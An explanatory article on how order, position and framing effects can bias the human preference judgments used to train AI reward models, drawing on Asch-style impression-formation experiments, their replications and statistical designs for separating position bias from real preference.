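# Order and framing effects in the human preference ratings used to train AI systems

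## What do human raters do, and what could distort their answers?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of what those systems produce. Engineers use it when they cannot define a good result in code. Nobody has a formula for a helpful or tactful answer, for example, but most people can say which of two answers they would rather receive. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace the idea to two independent 2011 proposals for learning from comparisons of behaviour. Its best-known use now is in large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

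The people who give these judgments are raters (many papers say annotators or labellers). Psychologists have long found that people's judgments shift with the order of information, the wording of a question and single conspicuous traits. Solomon Asch, for example, changed people's impressions of a person by swapping "warm" for "cold" in the description. If raters of AI answers shift in the same ways, some of what a model learns from them is an accident of how the task was laid out.

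### One comparison from start to finish

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet, and a language model in training writes two answers. Answer A gives four short steps. Answer B gives the same steps with more explanation and ends with a warning to test the cleaner on a hidden patch. A rater, often a contractor working through a data company, reads the prompt and both answers and says which is better. This is a pairwise comparison. In an absolute rating, the rater would instead score one answer on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5.

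Raters who score one answer at a time have nothing to compare it with, so, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, they must keep their scores consistent from item to item on their own. Comparing answers gives raters a reference point, but the answer they prefer may still be poor. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers commonly train on comparisons and keep scores as supplementary data.

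Real tasks often combine scoring and comparison. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes one that the chip maker NVIDIA commissioned. Raters first scored both answers on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Then they picked one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and wrote down why. The researchers left out a tie option so that raters would look harder at small differences, though raters could declare both answers invalid. The comparison picked up differences that the scores missed, as 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores still showed a consistent preference for one answer.

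Three to five raters judged most pairs. The researchers kept the three most similar judgments on each pair and averaged them. They discarded pairs where even those three judgments differed widely, and pairs whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, usually a language model with its last layer modified to output a single score for an answer to a given prompt. The language model being trained then answers many more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Raters don't need to read any of these answers. Developers may repeat the cycle with new comparisons of the updated model's answers. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on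 the comparisons, which come from the same sort of rating task.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) still gives as the standard formulation:

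P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the short carpet answer scores 1.2 and the long one 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the formula gives a 69% chance that a rater prefers the short one. Equal scores give 50%. The chance depends only on the difference, so adding five to every score would not change it.

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The size of each adjustment is proportional to the probability the formula had given to the answer the rater did not pick. If the rater picks the short answer, which already had the higher score, that probability is 0.31, and the gap between the two scores widens a little. If the rater picks the long answer, the probability is 0.69, and the gap narrows by more than twice as much.

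In the psychological model behind the formula, each answer has a fixed worth, the rater perceives that worth with some random error, and she picks whichever answer looks better at that moment. Apart from this error, her choice depends only on the prompt and the two answers. The formula has no term for which answer was on the left, what the rater read five minutes earlier, or how the question was worded.

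Researchers have relaxed some of the model's assumptions about raters. Kaufmann and colleagues describe versions with a coefficient for how reliably a rater picks the better answer, as well as an influential 2017 system whose designers assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Both adjustments account for random errors but not for a consistent bias in one direction. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) notes that order and position effects in two-way choices are hard to diagnose without further modelling assumptions or counterbalancing (showing each order equally often).

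### Four kinds of order

More basically, the formula assumes that the rater had a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, drawing on decades of research into constructed preferences, which people form while answering rather than recall. For example, someone who has never thought about carpet stains has no existing opinion on whether a warning is worth an extra sentence. She forms one on the spot from whatever stands out, which can depend on the order in which she sees things.

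"Order" can mean several things in a rating task, including the order of sentences within an answer. Suppose the long carpet answer opened with its warning instead of ending with it. A rater who gives extra weight to what she reads first (a primacy effect) might then find the answer fussy, while one who gives extra weight to what she reads last (a recency effect) would have noticed the warning more at the end.

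The two answers in a pair also have positions, either left and right or top and bottom. A position effect is a shift in preference caused by this placement alone. For example, a rater might pick the short answer when it is on the left but the long one when the two are swapped.

The order of questions about a single item may also affect the ratings. A rater who has just marked an answer down for correctness may give it a lower helpfulness score than if helpfulness had come first. In the NVIDIA task, raters always scored the answers before giving their preferences. Their final preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness scores. Some of that agreement may come from raters staying consistent with the scores they had just given, but the fixed order makes it impossible to tell how much.

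Finally, the items a rater has already seen in a session can change later ratings, which is called a sequence effect. For example, a mediocre answer might get a 4 after ten careless answers but a 2 after ten excellent ones. Contrast between items is one possible cause. Kaufmann and colleagues also list growing familiarity with the task, preferences that change during the session, and effort that drops with fatigue or boredom.

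A developer can shuffle the order of responses in a pair, of questions, and of comparisons in a session, but not the order of sentences within a response, because that is part of the response itself. A response that opens with its conclusion may be easier to use, and a rater who prefers it for that reason is not making a mistake.

### Framing, and qualities that colour the rest

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by wording or presentation while the substance stays the same. The wording of the question can cause one. "Which answer is better?" and "Which answer is less bad?" ask for the same choice, but the second may lead raters to look for faults, and the long carpet answer has more text in which to find them. The wording of the answers can also cause one, as when a rater prefers an answer that describes a cleaner as removing nine stains in ten to one that describes it as failing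 on one in ten.

A frame affects training differently depending on whether it is in the question put to raters or in the answers they compare. The question is the same across the dataset, so its wording could tilt thousands of comparisons towards, say, shorter or more cautious answers. A frame in the material is part of one answer, and a language model can learn to write that way. If answers that say "nine in ten" win often enough, training can push the model towards that phrase regardless of how well the cleaner works.

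Raters may also disagree about what the question means, which is different from both of these cases. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Each of those raters may be perfectly consistent, but they are answering different questions.

Two more effects concern how raters judge the qualities of an answer. A central attribute, such as tone, changes how a rater understands the other attributes. For example, brevity seems respectful of the reader's time in a friendly answer but curt in a cold one. In a halo effect, an overall good or bad impression spreads to judgments of separate qualities, so a neatly formatted answer may get a higher mark for correctness although its facts are no better. The halo effect changes the mark a rater gives for a quality, but not what the rater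 understands that quality to mean.

### Random error and systematic error

Individual raters are inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found one who scored the same stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Raters also agree only moderately with each other. Kaufmann and colleagues report two well-known projects in which pairs of judges agreed about 73% of the time, although some of the disagreement will reflect real differences in taste.

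If this noise is random, it is a smaller problem than it looks. When 1,000 people choose between two equally good answers, the share picking the first will usually land within about three percentage points of 50%. With 100,000 people, it will usually land within about a third of a point. Random clicking does weaken the signal when one answer is better. If raters would prefer the short carpet answer 69% of the time, but a tenth of them click at random, its share drops to about 67%. It still wins, and more data still helps to show that it is better.

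Now suppose raters give whichever answer they see first a bonus equivalent to 0.2 on the reward model's scale. The first of two equally good answers then wins 55% of the time. If the same answer always comes first, the Bradley-Terry model gives it a higher score, because the model has no separate term for position. This error is systematic, so averaging over more raters makes the 55% estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

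Whether an effect is systematic depends partly on how the developer assembled the data. If the answers are placed in random order, each gets the position bonus half the time, and the bonus cancels out between equally good answers. If the newer model's answers always come second, the effect of position is mistaken for an effect of that model's style. Shuffling doesn't stop neat formatting from making an answer seem better in other ways, because the answer keeps its formatting in either position.

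In the NVIDIA data, raters preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have supplied more of the second responses, or that raters may have favoured what they read last. The percentages alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Discarding outliers and split judgments raised the agreement statistic from 0.49 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement, but this kind of filter removes raters who differ from the others, so it would not have removed a recency effect that they all shared.

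Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many distortions in preference data are systematic because they follow surface features of the text or the design of the task. They leave open how common such distortions are and how much they harm the finished model. RLHF-trained models work well in practice, and Ghafouri and colleagues allow that the distortions may be harmless in ordinary use.

### Where people still do the rating

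People no longer supply all the judgments. In mathematics and programming, developers can often check an answer automatically. For domains without such checks, *JudgmentBench* (2026) names two dominant forms of feedback in training: pairwise preferences and rubrics, which are lists of criteria for an answer to meet. A language model can apply a rubric or act as an AI rater, choosing between two answers in place of a person, though it has biases of its own. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human preference costs a dollar or more and an AI preference costs less than a cent.

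AI systems have largely taken over writing example answers for training, but Lambert reports that leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic studies find that AI preferences do about as well. How these companies balance the two is not public. His rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI data the reverse. This is a practitioner's generalisation, and order and framing effects are a reason to doubt that human data is low-bias. Lambert himself warns that preference data is prone to subtle biases, such as the outsized influence of an answer's opening, and that these can easily pass to the final model.

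Anthropic's own documents confirm that people are still involved. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, from June, mentions paid workers who help improve its models through "preference selection". The *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, lists preference data from reinforcement learning and adds that chats that users rate with thumbs buttons may be used in training. The summary does not give the proportions of human and AI preferences.

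Open recipes give more detail, and they rely heavily on a limited number of human judgments. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA trained the reward model on 82,000 pairs. These combine two human-rated datasets, of 10,000 and 40,000 pairs, with pairs that the developers generated using language models. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people checked a small "gold" set, and language models guided by those human preferences labelled a larger "silver" one.

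*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) replaces the Bradley-Terry reward model with a generative one, which writes out its reasoning about two answers before scoring and ranking them. The developers trained this model on human preferences and synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses this data and uses a reward model of the same kind to compare every pair of the language model's answers to a prompt. The human raters whose preferences trained the reward model did not judge any of those pairs.

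## What did experiments on first impressions find, and how well have they held up?

Much of what psychologists believe about order and central attributes goes back to ten experiments in Solomon Asch's *Forming Impressions of Personality* (1946). Asch asked how people combine several traits into an impression of one person. They might add up the traits one by one, or they might interpret each trait in light of the others, so that the same word could mean different things in different people.

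The subjects were college students, mostly women and mostly beginners in psychology. An experimenter read them a list of traits that supposedly belonged to one person, pausing about five seconds between words, and then read the list again. In the main experiments, the students wrote a short sketch of the person, then went through a checklist of opposites, such as generous and ungenerous, and picked the word in each pair that fit better.

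### One list in two orders

To test whether order matters, Asch had 34 students listen to a list of traits: intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious. Another 24 heard the list in reverse, with the bad traits first. Most of the first group described an able person with some faults, while most of the second described someone whose problems got in the way of his abilities. If people simply added traits up, both groups should have pictured the same person. The first group also tended to see "impulsive" and "critical" as strengths, while the second tended to see them as weaknesses.

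Asch reported that the check lists agreed with the sketches, but he ran no statistical tests, which were not yet customary. When groups are this small, the share choosing a word has to differ between them by roughly 26 percentage points before chance is an unlikely explanation.

He also gave both versions to another 24 students, always with the bad traits first. Fourteen said their impression changed when they heard the second version, and ten said it didn't. Some of those ten said they had waited for the whole list before making up their minds.

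In another pair of lists, Asch put one dubious trait, "evasive", either before or after six more favourable ones. The list that ended with "evasive" still tended to produce the better impression, but less clearly. Some students who heard the word last disregarded it because it didn't fit. For others it overturned the impression they had formed, so a jarring final item can sometimes outweigh all the earlier ones.

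### Warm and cold, polite and blunt

Asch's best-known experiment kept the order fixed and changed one word. Ninety students heard a person described as intelligent, skillful, industrious, warm, determined, practical and cautious. Another 76 heard the same list with "cold" in place of "warm". In the first group, 91% thought the person was generous, compared with 8% in the second.

The warm and cold persons seemed about equally honest, strong, serious and reliable. Asch took this as evidence against a halo effect, which should have changed those judgments too. *The Significance of Impression Formation*, a later blog post from Psychology in Action, applied chi-squared tests to his percentages to check whether the two groups differed by more than chance would explain. They differed significantly on 12 of the 18 qualities. One of the 12 was "important", which students chose more often for the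 cold person, whereas a simple halo effect would have led them to choose it more often for the warm one.

When Asch used "polite" and "blunt" instead, with groups of 19 and 26, the differences were much smaller. Psychology in Action found significant differences on only three of the 18 qualities. Groups this small would miss many modest effects, but sample size can't be the whole reason, since almost the same share of students judged the polite and blunt persons generous. Asch concluded that warmth was central to the impression and politeness peripheral. A simpler explanation may be that "cold" is a worse thing to call someone than "blunt", so it would hurt the impression more whether or not it changed how students understood the other traits.

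Asch thought that whether a trait was central depended on the other traits in the description. When he put "warm" in a list with obedient, weak, shallow, unambitious and vain, students ranked it as much less important, and one compared it to the affection of a dog. In a list with shrewd and unscrupulous, most took the warmth to be insincere. By the same reasoning, an assertive tone could be central in one AI answer and minor in another.

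### Kelley's classroom

*The Warm-Cold Variable in First Impressions of Persons* (Kelley, 1950) tested the same two words on students who met a real person instead of hearing a list of adjectives. Before a guest instructor taught 55 male students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, each student received a short biographical note about him. The notes were identical except that some called him "very warm" and others "rather cold", and the students did not know there were two versions. The instructor then led a twenty-minute discussion and left, and the students rated him on 15 scales.

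Students with different notes had therefore watched the same man in the same room. Kelley printed some of Asch's percentages beside his own average ratings, for which a lower number means closer to the quality named:

| Quality | Asch, "warm" list | Asch, "cold" list | Kelley, "very warm" note | Kelley, "rather cold" note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sociable | 91% | 38% | 5.6 | 10.4 |
| Popular | 84% | 28% | 4.0 | 7.4 |
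| Good-natured | 94% | 17% | 9.4 | 12.0 |
| Generous | 91% | 8% | 8.2 | 9.6 |
| Humorous | 77% | 13% | 8.3 | 11.7 |
| Humane | 86% | 31% | 8.6 | 11.0 |

All of Kelley's differences in the table were statistically significant except the one for generosity. The note barely affected ratings of intelligence, which averaged 4.8 and 5.1 in the two groups. It had the most effect on qualities close to warmth, such as sociability and consideration for others, so Kelley argued that a halo effect could explain only part of the result. Students also described the same conduct differently. Several who expected a cold man called him intolerant, while several who expected a warm one said he stuck to his principles.

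The note may also have changed what students did. Of those who expected a warm instructor, 56% joined the discussion, compared with 32% of the others, but this difference did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Two different men played the instructor, and some of their qualities were so obvious that the note barely changed how students judged them. One man was so plainly sure of himself that students found him proud whichever note they had read. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of reading it first, because every student read it before seeing the instructor.

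### Why early traits might count for more

Asch's own explanation of the order effect was that early traits change the meaning of later ones. Listeners form an impression from the first words and interpret the rest to fit it. For example, stubbornness looks like conviction in a person first described as intelligent, but like spite in one first described as envious.

Asch had some direct evidence that neighbouring words affect how people understand a trait. When students were asked for synonyms of "strong", those who had heard it after "kind, wise, honest, calm" offered words such as "fearless" and "helpful", while those who had heard it after "cruel, shrewd, unscrupulous, calm" offered "ruthless" and "overbearing". In another experiment, Asch split the six-trait list in half and told 52 students that the halves described two people, then revealed that they described the same person. Of the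 52, 32 found it hard to form a single impression, compared with 9 of the 24 students who had heard all six traits together from the start. The first group had already imagined two characters, and many said that some of the words changed meaning when they had to merge the two.

This evidence relies heavily on what people said about their own thinking. A halo effect could also produce the same answers. A student who dislikes the cruel person may write "ruthless" to say something bad about him, even if "strong" means the same to her in both lists.

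A second explanation is that attention declines as the list goes on, so later traits count for less. *Number averaging behavior* (1970) describes two experiments in which people saw numbers one after another and then guessed their average. The guesses leaned strongly towards the early numbers. A 7 means the same thing after a 9 as after a 2, so a change of meaning is an unlikely cause. The pattern resembled earlier results with personality traits, which suggests that traits could also produce a primacy effect without changing meaning, though it doesn't show that their meanings stay fixed.

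Listeners might also give the first trait extra weight because they reasonably assume that a speaker mentions the most important things first. Sullivan (2019), in *The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation*, tested this explanation by telling some people that a person had compiled the list of traits and others that a computer had put it in random order. If the explanation were right, the primacy effect should have disappeared for the computer's list. Across five experiments with 2,882 participants, Sullivan found a small primacy effect and no evidence for this explanation.

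### Impressions as weighted averages

The psychologist Norman Anderson proposed that people combine traits by averaging them. Each trait has a value, which is how favourable it is, and a weight, which is how much it counts. The impression is then

R = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + ... + wₙsₙ) / (w₀ + w₁ + ... + wₙ)

where s₁ to sₙ are the values of the traits in the order heard and w₁ to wₙ are their weights. The terms s₀ and w₀ stand for the impression the listener had before hearing anything.

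Suppose, for illustration, that Asch's six traits have the values 3, 2, 1, -1, -2 and -3, and that the listener's initial impression has no weight. If the weights fall from 6 for the first trait to 1 for the last, the weighted sum is 18 + 10 + 4 - 3 - 4 - 3 = 22. Dividing by the total weight of 21 gives about +1.05. Reversing the traits under the same weights gives about -1.05. With equal weights, both orders give zero. A neutral initial impression with a weight of 4 would shrink the first result to 22/25, or 0.88, because the listener would keep some of her initial neutrality.

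If readers average the points in an answer rather than add them up, a weaker point can make them like the answer less. Suppose an answer makes two excellent points, each worth 3, and its author adds a passable one worth 1. The sum rises from 6 to 7, but the average drops from 3 to about 2.3.

Averaging fits well with the attention account, since fading attention would produce these falling weights. It conflicts with Asch's account over the traits' values. Birnbaum (1972) explains that users of such models usually assume that a trait's weight does not depend on its value, and that its effect does not depend on which other traits are present, whereas Asch thought that a trait's meaning depended on the other traits.

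An order effect alone can't show which mechanism produced it. If all six weights stay equal but the first two traits shift the value of each later trait by one point in their own direction, the values in forward order become 3, 2, 2, 0, -1 and -2, which average about +0.67. In reverse order, the average is about -0.67. Both mechanisms make a person look better when the good traits come first, so an experimenter needs another measure, such as the synonyms, to tell the mechanisms apart.

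### When the last item counts for more

Weights that fall with each new item can only produce primacy, yet people sometimes give more weight to what came last. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed the belief-adjustment model in 1992 to predict when each happens. In this model, a person holds a current belief, called the anchor, and adjusts it for new evidence. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues point out in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* that a key assumption of the model is that the same unfavourable evidence lowers a high anchor more than a low one. For example, bad news would lower your opinion of someone you admire more than your opinion of someone you already distrust.

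A simplified version puts belief on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives each piece of evidence a strength v:

- after favourable evidence, new belief = old belief + (1 - old belief) × v
- after unfavourable evidence, new belief = old belief - old belief × v

Suppose a rater starts with a belief of 0.5 and sees one good and one bad item, both of strength 0.4. If the good item comes first, her belief rises to 0.70 and then falls to 0.42. If the bad item comes first, it falls to 0.30 and then rises to 0.58. She ends up more favourable when the good item comes last, which is a recency effect. When both items are favourable, their order makes no difference in this version.

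This arithmetic applies when people update after every item. Hogarth and Einhorn thought that people who judge only once, at the end, may instead take the first item as their anchor and make a single adjustment for everything after it. The later items then share one correction, which favours the first. But if the material is complex, people find it hard to hold it all in mind until the end, so they update as they go even when nobody asks them to. Over a long series they also grow tired or less responsive to new evidence, which pushes towards primacy. For a mixture of good and bad evidence, the predictions are:

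| Material | Judging after each item | Judging once at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short series, simple items | Recency | Primacy |
| Short series, complex items | Recency | Recency |
| Long series | Push towards primacy | Push towards primacy |

"Short" here means up to about a dozen items. Asch's order experiment used six single words and one judgment at the end, so the model predicts primacy for it.

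*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) supports the account of recency. People who evaluated conflicting evidence showed recency effects, which were larger when the pieces of evidence were further apart in value. Similarly, in the simplified formula, the two orders end 0.16 apart with strengths of 0.4 but only 0.04 apart with strengths of 0.2. Some participants received training meant to help them with the task, and they still showed recency.

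### What later researchers could reproduce

Asch's warm-cold result held up in an early replication. Kelley notes that the psychologists Mensh and Wishner repeated several of the experiments in 1947 because they were dissatisfied with the mix of students in Asch's sample, and their data closely matched his. Another psychologist, Luchins, also repeated some of the experiments, but he criticised the method as artificial and disputed some of Asch's interpretations.

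Nauts, Langer and colleagues (2014) ran the most thorough modern replication of Asch's substitutions and reused his title, *Forming Impressions of Personality*. They registered their plans in advance and randomly assigned 1,023 online participants to one of seven lists. The lists covered the warm-cold and polite-blunt experiments and the one in which "warm" became peripheral. The researchers did not test the order of traits.

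The researchers scored each written description by subtracting the number of negative words from the number of positive ones. The average score was clearly higher for the warm person (3.24) than for the cold one (1.77). Swapping "polite" for "blunt" made no detectable difference. Asch's claim about context also held up, since "warm" and "cold" ranked as the least important traits when they appeared among traits such as "weak" and "vain".

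The replication by Nauts and colleagues did not support the claim that warmth matters more than competence in forming an impression. Later writers attributed this claim to Asch, but Nauts and colleagues point out that he never made it. Only 19.5% of those who read the warm list ranked "warm" as the most important trait, while 55.3% chose "intelligent". Opinion on "cold" was split, with 30.0% ranking it first and 29.2% ranking it last. More than half of the descriptions of the warm person that a coder examined did not refer to warmth. Asch's own data did not support the claim either, as 6 of his 42 students ranked "warm" first, which is the one in seven expected by chance. Nauts and colleagues caution, however, that people may not know which traits influenced them.

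FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts and classes the 2014 study as a failure. That label fits the claim about warmth and competence, but the study did reproduce the change in tone between warm and cold. The atlas classes the other two attempts, Sullivan's experiments and a 2024 repetition of the warm-cold experiment by Pavlović and Kaiser, as mixed. Pavlović and Kaiser posted statistical results without an interpretation.

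The evidence on order is less consistent. Sullivan found a small primacy effect, which suggests that the contrast between Asch's two groups is a poor guide to the effect's usual size. *Matters Order* (2019) reports a strong primacy effect in three preregistered experiments with nearly 900 participants. These experiments used indirect measures, which infer how much someone likes a person without asking for a rating, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with Sullivan's.

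Primacy disappeared when people judged video recordings instead of descriptions. Wiedenroth, Wessels and Leising (2020), in *There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception*, had 1,395 people judge recordings of 200 others in ten situations. They expected a primacy effect, but judgments from the later situations were more closely related to the overall impression. They attributed this to growing acquaintance with the person. The belief-adjustment model would also predict recency here, because participants judged the situations as they went. Under either explanation, the primacy found with trait lists does not always extend to richer material.

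### From a trait list to a written answer

Asch's students heard single words at a fixed pace and could not go back, whereas a rater of AI answers can reread the opening, skip the middle or search for one fact. If primacy occurs because people pay less attention to later items, rereading could weaken it, while a hurried rater who stops after the first paragraph could show more of it than Asch's students did.

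The words in a trait list are also unusually open to interpretation. "Impulsive" can be a virtue or a fault, and nothing else about the imaginary person settles which. An instruction to blot a wine stain before rinsing it is less ambiguous. If the instruction is wrong and the rater notices, a friendly opening doesn't make it right. Similarly, the instructor's self-assurance was obvious to Kelley's students whichever note they had read. Impressions of tone, tact or general helpfulness depend more on interpretation, so early or conspicuous details are more likely to influence them.

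Asch's students also had to imagine one coherent person, which gave them a reason to reconcile the traits. An answer need not have a coherent character, although a rater may still come to think of a chat assistant as a helpful or arrogant person. The rater may also be comparing two answers, and Asch never varied anything like the order in which the answers appear. In most of his experiments, students judged one description at a time, and they never had to choose the better one.

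The belief-adjustment model does not give a single prediction for a rater comparing two long answers either. Two long answers judged once at the end are a short series of complex items, which points to recency, but the dozens of sentences within each answer are a long series, which points to primacy. Researchers have also tried reversed trait lists on language models, but an AI rater's response to six adjectives is no better a guide than a person's to how people read two pages of advice.

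## How can an order or framing effect be told apart from a real preference?

Suppose a rater sees the two carpet answers side by side, with the short one on the left, and picks the short one. She may prefer it, she may lean towards whatever is on the left, or she may have no view and have clicked at random. If every rater sees the short answer on the left, adding more raters can't separate the first two explanations. A researcher has to collect more judgments of the same answers while changing one feature of the task.

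### Four ways to ask again

The cheapest design randomises the order across raters. Half of them see the short answer on the left, half see it on the right, and each judges the pair once. If position has no effect, the short answer should win equally often on both sides. Likewise, across a whole dataset shown in random order, the first answer should win about half the time, however good or bad the answers are. Nobody sees a pair twice, so memory can't interfere. But this design only measures the average position bias, so it can miss the effect if half the raters favour the left and half favour the right.

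Showing each rater the same pair of responses in both orders can reveal whether she tends to favor one position. She may remember her first choice and repeat it, so the swapped pair should come after a delay.

Researchers test for framing by keeping the answers in place and asking an equivalent question in different words. Deciding which wordings are equivalent is difficult. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as a pair. They reject "accurate" against "accurate and complete", because the longer question adds a criterion. They also accept a pair that asks how harmful and how dangerous a prompt is, but this pair is more doubtful, because an insult can be harmful without being dangerous. A rater who scores an insult differently on the two questions may have understood both.

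An identical repeat shows a rater the same item again later, with nothing else changed. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, in a different session if possible and with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5% of judgments at 50 cents each adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They consider 15 to 20 repeats enough to estimate one rater's consistency reliably, which seems optimistic, because a rater who agrees with herself 80% of the time in the long run could easily give the same answer on only 13 of 20 repeats, or on 19.

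### A position term

The Bradley-Terry model has no term for position, but adding one is simple:

logit P(first answer chosen) = d + b

The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 - p)), the logarithm of the odds. Here d is the first answer's score minus the second's, and b is the bonus for coming first. When b is zero, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. A negative b means raters favour whichever answer comes second.

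In the earlier example, the short carpet answer had a lead of 0.8. With a first-place bonus of 0.2, its logit is 1.0 when it comes first, so it wins 73% of the time, and 0.6 when it comes second, so it wins 65% of the time. A researcher who has both percentages can convert them to logits. Half their sum is 0.8, the real difference between the answers, and half their difference is 0.2, the position bonus. A researcher who has only the 73% can't separate the two, because a lead of 1.0 with no position effect would fit it equally well.

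This version of the model assumes that the bonus is the same for every rater and every pair. It also implies that position matters most when the answers are close. A bonus of 0.2 raises an answer's chance of being chosen from 50% to 55% when the two are otherwise even, but only from 95.3% to 96.1% when the answer already leads by 3.

Careless clicking would produce a different pattern. Suppose raters give the first answer no such bonus but pick it without reading 10% of the time. An evenly matched pair would again split 55 to 45. But the answer with a lead of 3 would lose 14% of the time when shown second, compared with 6% under the constant bonus. Pairs with an obvious winner can therefore help distinguish a slight bias toward the first answer from inattention.

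### Separating content from order

Some tasks record how strongly a rater prefers an answer as well as which one she picks. Let s(A,B) be her score when A comes first, with positive numbers favouring the first answer and negative numbers favouring the second. If she also judges the pair in the opposite order, her two scores split into:

- a content part, ½[s(A,B) - s(B,A)]
- an order part, ½[s(A,B) + s(B,A)]

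Suppose a rater compares a short answer with a long one on a scale from -2 to +2, where positive scores favour the answer shown first. She gives +2 when the short answer comes first and -1 when the long answer comes first, so she favours the short answer both times, but less strongly when it comes second. The content part is ½(2 + 1) = 1.5 in favour of the short answer, and the order part is ½(2 - 1) = 0.5 in favour of whichever answer comes first. If the scores follow the position model exactly, so that s(A,B) = d + b and s(B,A) = -d + b, the content part equals d and the order part equals b.

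For a single pair, the apparent order effect also includes random error, since a rater who happened to be more generous the second time they rated the pair would produce the same kind of difference. Averaging over many pairs cancels out random error but not a shared lean towards one position.

A study can go badly wrong if it doesn't separate the effect of order from the effect of content. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) re-examined a small evaluator model trained to predict which of two replies a person had preferred. An earlier version of the paper had reported 95.2% accuracy, but its test always put the preferred reply first. In the new test, accuracy was 94.9% in that order and 19.2% when the replies were swapped. The evaluator chose the first reply in both orders for 75.8% of pairs. The content part of its score, taken alone, identified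 the preferred reply 64.7% of the time. These figures describe a program, so they don't show how strongly order affects people, but the same arithmetic applies to human scores.

Kirin had checked the earlier version for order effects by swapping the replies in 100 pairs, but this check could not detect a constant bonus for the first reply. The scores in the two orders had a correlation of -0.94, which looked reassuring because a good evaluator should reverse its score when the replies are swapped. However, if d is the evaluator's preference between the replies and b is the bonus, the two scores are d + b and -d + b, which are perfectly negatively correlated across pairs however large b is.

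Randomizing the order would not have made this evaluator reliable either. Its accuracy would have been 57.1%, halfway between its results in the two fixed orders. Shuffling leaves a position effect in each judgment, which acts as noise, so a developer who shuffles should still record which answer came first so that the model can estimate b.

### Why exact repeats are necessary

Raters sometimes change their choice when they judge the same pair again in the same order, so a test that swaps the order should be compared with an exact repeat. Suppose 25% of choices switch to the other answer when the positions are swapped, and 20% switch on an exact repeat. About four-fifths of the switches in the swap test would probably have happened anyway, and only the other 5 percentage points are evidence of an order effect.

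Those 5 points can still reflect a large position effect. Let p₁ be the chance that a rater picks answer A when it comes first, and p₂ the chance when it comes second. If her two judgments are independent, the flip rates are:

- positions swapped: p₁(1 - p₂) + p₂(1 - p₁)
- exact repeat, averaged over the two orders: p₁(1 - p₁) + p₂(1 - p₂)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves (p₁ - p₂)². The square root of 0.05 is about 0.22, so a 5-point difference in flip rates means that position changes A's chance of winning by about 22 points, for example from 76% to 98%. With many raters and pairs, the difference in flip rates is the average of these squared shifts, so biases toward the first and second positions add up instead of cancelling.

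The direction of the flips shows whether raters tend to favour the same position. If every rater in this example favoured the answer shown first, raters would pick the first answer both times in about 24 of every 100 swapped pairs, and the second answer both times in only about one. If half the raters favoured each position, the two outcomes would be equally common.

Ghafouri and colleagues note that people seldom rate the same answer twice in the more widely used RLHF datasets. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like answers that draw on their personal details, included a small repeat test. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% for answers they had first called "much better" and 58.6% for those they had called "slightly better".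 Some of the mismatches may be ties, because participants could also rate the answers as about the same.

The researchers dropped the slight preferences from their later tests because of this low consistency. The Bradley-Terry model predicts less consistency for close pairs, but the groups contained only 46 and 29 comparisons, so chance could easily explain the 15-point gap. A repeat test like this can be a baseline for a swap test only if each answer appears on the same side each time.

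In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two AI answers were, then rated some pairs again after a delay with the order reversed. Every new rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. Had the ratings changed a lot, the researchers could not have told whether the order or the repetition was responsible. The stability suggests that neither had a large effect, but the reversal could still have moved half the ratings by one point. There is also less reason to expect order to affect similarity ratings than preferences.

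That study included pairs of identical answers to check that raters recognised them. In a preference task, such a pair would measure the position bonus directly, because d is exactly zero. But raters would probably notice that the answers are the same, and may then not choose as they normally would.

### How many judgments it takes

In the NVIDIA data described earlier, Response 2 won 53.3% of the tasks in which raters preferred one response. A study with random order would need about 1,800 decided pairs to detect a lean of this size:

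n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.533 × 0.467)) / 0.033]² ≈ 1,800

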